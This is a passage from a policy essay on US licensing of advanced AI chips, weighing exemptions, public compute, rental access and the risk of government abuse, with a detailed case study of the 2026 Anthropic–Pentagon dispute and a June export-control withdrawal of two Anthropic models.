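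Widder and colleagues found that even the most open AI projects usually lease their computing power from large technology companies, so openness alone doesn't create much competition. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from West's employer, the AI Now Institute, repeats the institute's 2023 view that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in big technology companies. On this view, leaving chip sales to the market also protects the leading companies.

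### Exempting small buyers

Sastry and colleagues want compute rules to exclude small-scale and consumer hardware. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a related approach, in which rules for frontier AI would cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. If buyers needed a licence only above 1,000 or 5,000 H100s, the first three buyers in the table could carry on as before. This would answer most of the objection about universities and small open projects, if officials kept the limit up to date. A limit equivalent to eight H100s would allow only two GB300s, and laboratories will eventually replace their old chips with ones at least that fast.

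The exemption does less for anyone who wants to grow, or who wants to study the largest models. Academics can rarely afford to study those models now. Pilz and colleagues note that academics have often provided independent scrutiny of AI, but that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can be too expensive for them. An exempt university could still run small experiments, but it would be no closer to checking what the leading companies say about their largest models.

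The fourth buyer in the table could probably afford a licence. If the rule required a government contract instead, with the same limit, the buyer would have to find a government customer or stop growing.

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critical reply to Sastry and colleagues, argues that a cap on total computation for every company would be better than a licence, because an agency that decides applications one by one can favour established companies, while a cap treats a start-up and Google alike. A cap would also bind the largest companies first, so it would limit their lead more than a licence would. But it would have to be low enough to stop politically powerful companies from carrying out their existing plans, and the essay predicts that politics will almost certainly prevent a neutral cap.

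### Publicly funded compute

The government could also give researchers computing power directly. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The foundation's current award for ACCESS, an older programme that shares research computers among more than 2,000 institutions, ends in 2027.

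These programmes are small compared with private spending. The largest academic computing commitment in US history is $457 million over ten years, for a facility at the University of Texas at Austin, according to BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026). At the 2025 price, the full amount would buy about 17,600 H100s, roughly half the number needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. The five big cloud operators together spent that much every five and a half hours in the June quarter, although not all of their spending was on AI.

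Public money can also end up with the companies it is meant to counterbalance. AI Now says the original plan for the National AI Research Resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with big cloud companies. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* objects that the government would be funding GPUs for organisations that lobby it. A public system that owned its chips would avoid the first problem but not the second.

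Even a generous public compute programme would mainly help research, and would do little for companies without a federal contract. A start-up needs chips for its customers as well as its experiments, and it can't plan a business around an allocation that an agency might not renew. Public compute would make a contract requirement much less of a problem for universities without a federal contract, although researchers at smaller universities would still have to write good applications.

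### Renting from a licence holder

If only licensed cloud providers could buy large numbers of chips, other companies could still rent from them. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers this way, without owning many chips. But they can spend billions of dollars and negotiate with several providers at once, which a small company can't.

A purchase rule would protect the big cloud companies most, and some of them compete with their own customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also owns DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. If buying chips became harder, Google would lose less than Anthropic, which would find it harder to stop renting from Google.

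A supplier can also change the terms of access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers criticised it. Konwinski worries that a company controlling access to the best technology can start to see itself as its governor. That case involved a model, but a cloud provider with few licensed competitors would have similar power over its customers' computing.

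Congress could make equal treatment of customers a condition of the provider's licence. AI Now suggests learning from earlier non-discrimination rules, which governments have used against companies with monopoly power over essential infrastructure. A provider might have to publish its prices and give its own AI laboratory no priority over outside customers. Compliance would be hard to check when chips are scarce, since the provider could say it had already promised them to someone else. The rule also wouldn't help hospitals or security researchers who need to keep data on their own machines.

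A company that rents chips and dislikes its provider could apply to buy its own under a purchase licence. If buying required a government contract instead, a company without federal business, however careful or well funded, would have to keep renting from a company that had some.

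## Whether it would give the government too much power

A government that decides who may buy advanced chips can attach conditions to its permission. Opponents of chip controls worry that officials with wide discretion could use this power against critics, or against companies that compete with their friends. A government that also controlled the best AI, or the companies that run it, would depend less on the people who normally restrain it, and might be very hard to remove. Each step of this argument is less certain than the one before.

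The government could use its control over chip purchases to impose conditions on AI developers, but the pressure would build fairly slowly. A developer that couldn't buy new chips would still have its old ones, but at recent growth rates its share of the world's compute would fall by more than half within a year. A company trying to stay at the frontier would accept a lot to avoid that, including conditions unrelated to safety. If the rule also covered rented chips, a developer that relied on them could lose compute immediately.

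Officials wouldn't need to refuse many companies to frighten the rest. One well-known refusal might be enough.

Governments need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Soldiers may not fire on a crowd, and officials may resign or leak documents. AI could weaken this check by taking over much of the work of surveillance and eventually of fighting, so a president who wanted to ignore a court or an election would need fewer people's help. A rule about buying chips doesn't by itself give the government this kind of AI. Officials would also need the licensed companies to obey them, and everyone else to lack good alternatives. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the danger looks smaller under an American purchase licence than under a worldwide system that also stopped companies from training open models.

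Some critics think that permanent authoritarian rule could be worse than human extinction, because it could involve suffering on a vast scale. Some of them support export controls and identity checks for customers, but the critics complain that people who want much stricter rules count the risk from AI and not the risk from the rules. Suppose that strict controls would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 7% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 4%. The controls would be worth having if the two outcomes were equally bad, but not if the dictatorship were more than one and a half times as bad. Nobody knows the real numbers, and critics point out that the rules are more dangerous in a country whose democracy is already weakening.

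### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was a trusted supplier to the US military until early 2026. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

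In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second implied that it was essential.

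Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the agreement covered classified systems, and suggests that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic because it tried to negotiate. In a memo to employees that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

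Hegseth's announcement could have deprived Anthropic of its chips even though no law required permission to have them. Taken literally, his words would have made Google and Amazon, its main cloud providers, choose between serving Anthropic and keeping their Pentagon cloud contract. The formal designation in March was much narrower and only excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems.

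### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A power to exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
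| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim. Its remaining argument was a lack of trust, which the memo blamed largely on Anthropic's public criticism. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

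Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no fair chance to respond. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, disagrees. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude, as the president's order did.

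The appeals court in Washington was much more willing to trust the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the company were enough reason to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. If unpredictability were enough, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it chose, and it could easily claim distrust as well.

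In September the same two judges, forming the majority, held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Samuel Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

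### If Anthropic's chips had depended on the contract

Suppose that in February 2026 a developer had needed a Pentagon contract to get advanced chips. No such rule existed.

If buying advanced AI chips had required a government contract, the Pentagon could have cut off Anthropic's supply just by ending the contract, without a designation, a memo about sabotage or a threat to other contractors. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Under such a requirement, that ordinary decision could have done more damage than the measures Lin found unlawful.

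Anthropic could still have sued, but its case would have been harder to win. The government may not end a contract to punish someone for criticism, but courts give it more leeway as a customer than as a regulator. They weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's need to run its operations well. Lin thought this more lenient test didn't apply, because the measures went far beyond ending a contract. Anthropic's lawyers could have said the same about losing access to chips, and they might have won. But Hegseth could plausibly have answered that he only wanted a supplier without restrictions.

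If the condition covered only purchases, Anthropic could have kept renting chips from Google and Amazon, and would mainly have lost the chance to buy its own. If it also covered renting, Anthropic could have lost nearly all of its compute. Accepting a contract with any federal agency would have protected the company for less than a day, because Trump's order covered every agency.

The negotiations would probably have gone differently too. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms even though, by its own estimate, the measures that followed could have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It could survive without the Pentagon as a customer, but perhaps not without chips. Nobody can know whether it would have given in. Other developers would have had the same reason to avoid a dispute, so the public might never have heard about the disagreement over surveillance.

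### The June withdrawal

In June the government stopped Anthropic from offering two of its models, this time under export law. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to the most advanced models. The order made access voluntary and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final version cut this to 30. According to Lawfare, the disclaimer about licensing was left over from a dispute over whether the system would really stay voluntary.

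Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. Officials lifted the controls after the company agreed to add safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called this use of export controls unprecedented.

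Michael gave his version in October, saying that the government had discovered that one of the models was "jailbroken", meaning that people could get around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. He said the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026)).

If Michael's version is right, the case also supports giving the government some emergency power. A model that helps people break into computers could do a lot of harm in a few days, and courts rarely act that fast. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes how the administration has handled AI, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

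The action also changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. No law required OpenAI to delay a wider release, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't cooperate. Altman called the limited release "bad news" for everyone who had expected an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

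By early August the administration had reportedly finished the framework that the order called for, but would not publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. His October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, had already called the order a de facto licensing system in June (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models the government would approve (PYMNTS).

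Without published rules, nobody outside the government can tell whether a decision was made for safety or out of a grudge. The government was fighting Anthropic in two courts when it sent the letter, so the letter could look like retaliation. But officials also held back OpenAI, with which they had much better relations, which suggests that their security concerns were real. The Center for American Progress describes a worse abuse that the same secrecy could hide, in which an administration counts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

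Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, now manages the government's relations with AI developers as a vice chair of a White House task force. When an interviewer asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said yes.

A licence to buy chips would give officials a slower and less visible way to harm an AI company than taking its product offline. If they refused a purchase, customers could keep using the company's existing products and would have no immediate reason to complain. The loss would come a year or two later, when the company lacked models it would otherwise have trained. Officials might therefore find it easier to keep up an unfair refusal.

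### Eggs, milk and Xanax

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks people greatly exaggerate how much regulating chips would threaten freedom. When readers called Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, Orwellian, he argued that its rules for chips resemble those governments have long applied to many ordinary products.

His main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Both the factories that produce these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would say they live in a dictatorship because of it. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices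 by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3% increase in about a month.

Alexander distinguishes the direct harm of a rule from the harm caused by enforcing it. Banning cocaine led to police raids on homes and the growth of drug cartels, which damaged freedom far more than losing access to cocaine did. He sees no reason to expect similar effects from paperwork for chip factories and cloud companies. He also points out that banks already monitor ordinary payments, and that OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada.

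Regulating chips need not mean watching everyone, because officials can inspect a few hundred data centres without looking inside anyone's home. But the comparison with medicines is a little less reassuring than Alexander suggests, because pharmacies record each patient's prescriptions in a database that doctors across the state can see.

The comparison with pharmacy licences is a much weaker answer to the worry about discretion. The government was able to put pressure on Anthropic without spying on anyone, because it had something the company wanted and was free to withhold it. A pharmacy that criticises the president can usually keep its licence because the rules are public and fairly settled, and officials have little to gain from closing it. They could gain much more from controlling a leading AI developer.

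### Home computers and expanding rules

Many of Alexander's readers were more worried about their own machines. One runs old server hardware at home because it is powerful for its price. Today's data-centre chips will eventually be just as cheap, and a fixed limit on computing power might then cover a hobbyist's computer. This reader would accept a rule only if it exempted anything that runs from an ordinary 120-volt socket.

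An exemption for chips that can run on one ordinary American socket would be fairly practical. The socket supplies up to 1,800 watts, and an H100 needs about 1,250 watts, including its share of the server, so the exemption would allow about one H100 today. That is well below every limit discussed earlier except a rule covering all A100s. As chips became more efficient, people could do more with the same socket without asking for a higher limit. But if a dangerous model ever needed only 1,800 watts to train, the rule wouldn't cover it.

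Readers also objected to Plan A's suggestion that manufacturers might one day redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. Graphics and AI both depend on multiplying grids of numbers. A chip that couldn't do this would be useless for games, and a chip that did it only for approved purposes would have to monitor what its owner was doing. Defenders replied that a manufacturer could make a chip inefficient at AI rather than incapable of it. This may work against large training runs, where a tenfold loss of efficiency matters a lot, but it would work less well if better methods made training much cheaper.

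The most serious objection is that the rules would keep expanding. Chipmakers would design products just below the limit, officials would widen the definition to cover them, and after several rounds it might include most computers. A defender answered that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food inspectors tolerate a few rodent hairs in a jar of apple butter, and nobody considers that oppressive. But chipmakers can earn billions by getting as close to a limit as possible, an incentive that apple butter producers don't have.

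US export controls give this objection some support, since officials twice widened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed for China. But in January 2026 they relaxed the rules for the H200, a much faster chip, in return for a payment. The rules seem to change with politics and money rather than steadily expand, which is also a concern.

Some critics also reject the comparison with uranium. A power station can burn uranium under close supervision while millions of people use the electricity without anyone checking on them. AI chips are useful for almost anything, and nobody has found a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. The privacy problem is small if officials only record who owns large numbers of chips, but it becomes serious if they try to control what people compute, which many supporters of chip controls eventually want.

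### Whether an unregulated race would be worse

Alexander also argues that leaving AI unregulated would concentrate power more than regulating it would. If people keep control of AI, he expects the race to end with one company far ahead, as Google is in search. Unlike Google, this company could collect most of what the world now pays for human work, and its government would then want a share of that power. The company and the government might gradually merge, or one might seize control of the other, and either way ordinary people would have little say.

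Plan A is meant to stop any one company or government from getting too far ahead, by slowing the leaders and helping others catch up. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander thinks anyone who rejects the plan should explain how else to achieve its aim.

The prediction depends on measures that a simple chip rule doesn't include, such as a duty to publish research. Alexander is therefore less confident in it than those who wrote the plan. He concedes that a less idealistic government could ban new open models, which concentrates power, and leave out the measures that spread it. He considers the ban a loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies would still give away models that cost $10 billion to train. An American rule requiring a government contract to buy chips would differ even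 more from the plan, since it would restrict who gets chips and do nothing to spread them.

The two disputes with Anthropic suggest another reason to want a licensing law. Even without one, the government put great pressure on the company by using procurement and export laws, which will remain if Congress does nothing. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the June case as evidence that AI needs a more stable system of regulation. A licence with clear limits might leave officials with less discretion than they have now, but only if Congress also restricted the older powers. Otherwise the licence would give officials another way to threaten companies.

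### Safeguards, tested on the two cases

One safeguard is to publish the criteria for a licence and require the agency to approve everyone who meets them. This would have helped Anthropic a great deal in February, because the company had passed security checks much stricter than most chip buyers would face, and its views on surveillance would have been irrelevant. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends First Amendment protections in any licensing system for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Congress could add similar protections to a chip licence. A duty to approve wouldn't make sense if chip buyers needed a government contract instead, because agencies would then have to buy something from every qualified company.

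With published criteria, Anthropic would have known before June how well its safeguards had to resist jailbreaks. Some criteria might have to stay secret so that developers couldn't prepare their models for the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on compute or ability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. Even with published criteria, officials would want an emergency power for dangers the criteria didn't mention, and they would probably have used it in June.

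One of the laws behind the Pentagon's designation already required officials to consult colleagues, give written reasons and consider milder measures. Michael's memo is dated the Monday after Hegseth announced his decision. The requirement didn't prevent the designation, but it gave Judge Lin a record to examine, and the weakness of that record helped Anthropic win. A hearing beforehand would have been better still. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's access to installed models.

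Court review would have helped Anthropic less in June. In March, it took Anthropic 17 days after suing to get an order blocking the government's measures, which is fast for a court. If it had sued on the day of the Commerce letter and won just as quickly, it would have saved about two days. Export law also gives companies little access to the courts. A company waiting for chips can survive a delay more easily than one whose main product is offline, so court review suits a purchase licence better than an emergency order. But the government would surely cite national security to defend refusing a licence, and the September ruling suggests some judges would accept that without looking closely.

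The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had no expiry date. If it had expired after 90 days, officials would have had to justify renewing it at the start of June. By then the White House had held friendly talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model, so officials would have struggled to explain why the company was still a threat. A two-week limit on the June order would have ended it five days earlier, unless officials had renewed it.

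Expiry dates would work against buyers if Congress applied them to the licences themselves. A company that had to renew its licence every year would have to stay on good terms with officials. It would be safer for restrictions to expire automatically and for licences to continue until the agency proved a breach.

If a separate agency had controlled chip licences, Hegseth would have had to persuade it to act against Anthropic. Presidents normally can't dismiss the heads of independent agencies just for disagreeing with them, although the Supreme Court has narrowed this protection since 2020. But an independent agency might still follow the president's lead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for a chip licensing agency, is supposed to be independent, yet the day after Trump's order in February it turned down a request to use Claude and said that its use was strictly prohibited.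 That decision concerned the commission's own software, and the commission might defend a licence holder more firmly. The Federal Reserve's board, whose independence presidents have usually respected more, was one of the few defendants for which there was no evidence that they had carried out the order.

In June, an independent agency with its own experts might have given a more convincing assessment of the jailbreak than a private letter did. It might also have taken longer than two hours, and whether a slower assessment would have been better depends on how dangerous the model was.

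Under Plan A, the United States and China would monitor each other's chips so that neither government could secretly build far more powerful AI than everyone else. But this would have done little to help Anthropic in its February dispute with the Pentagon, because China had no reason to defend an American company. Two governments could even agree to ignore each other's treatment of critics.

A group that included democratic allies might have been more useful in June. The letter targeted foreign users, and allied governments would have wanted to know why their citizens and companies were losing access. They could have asked for evidence, and perhaps for an exemption. They would have had less reason to object if the order had affected only Americans.
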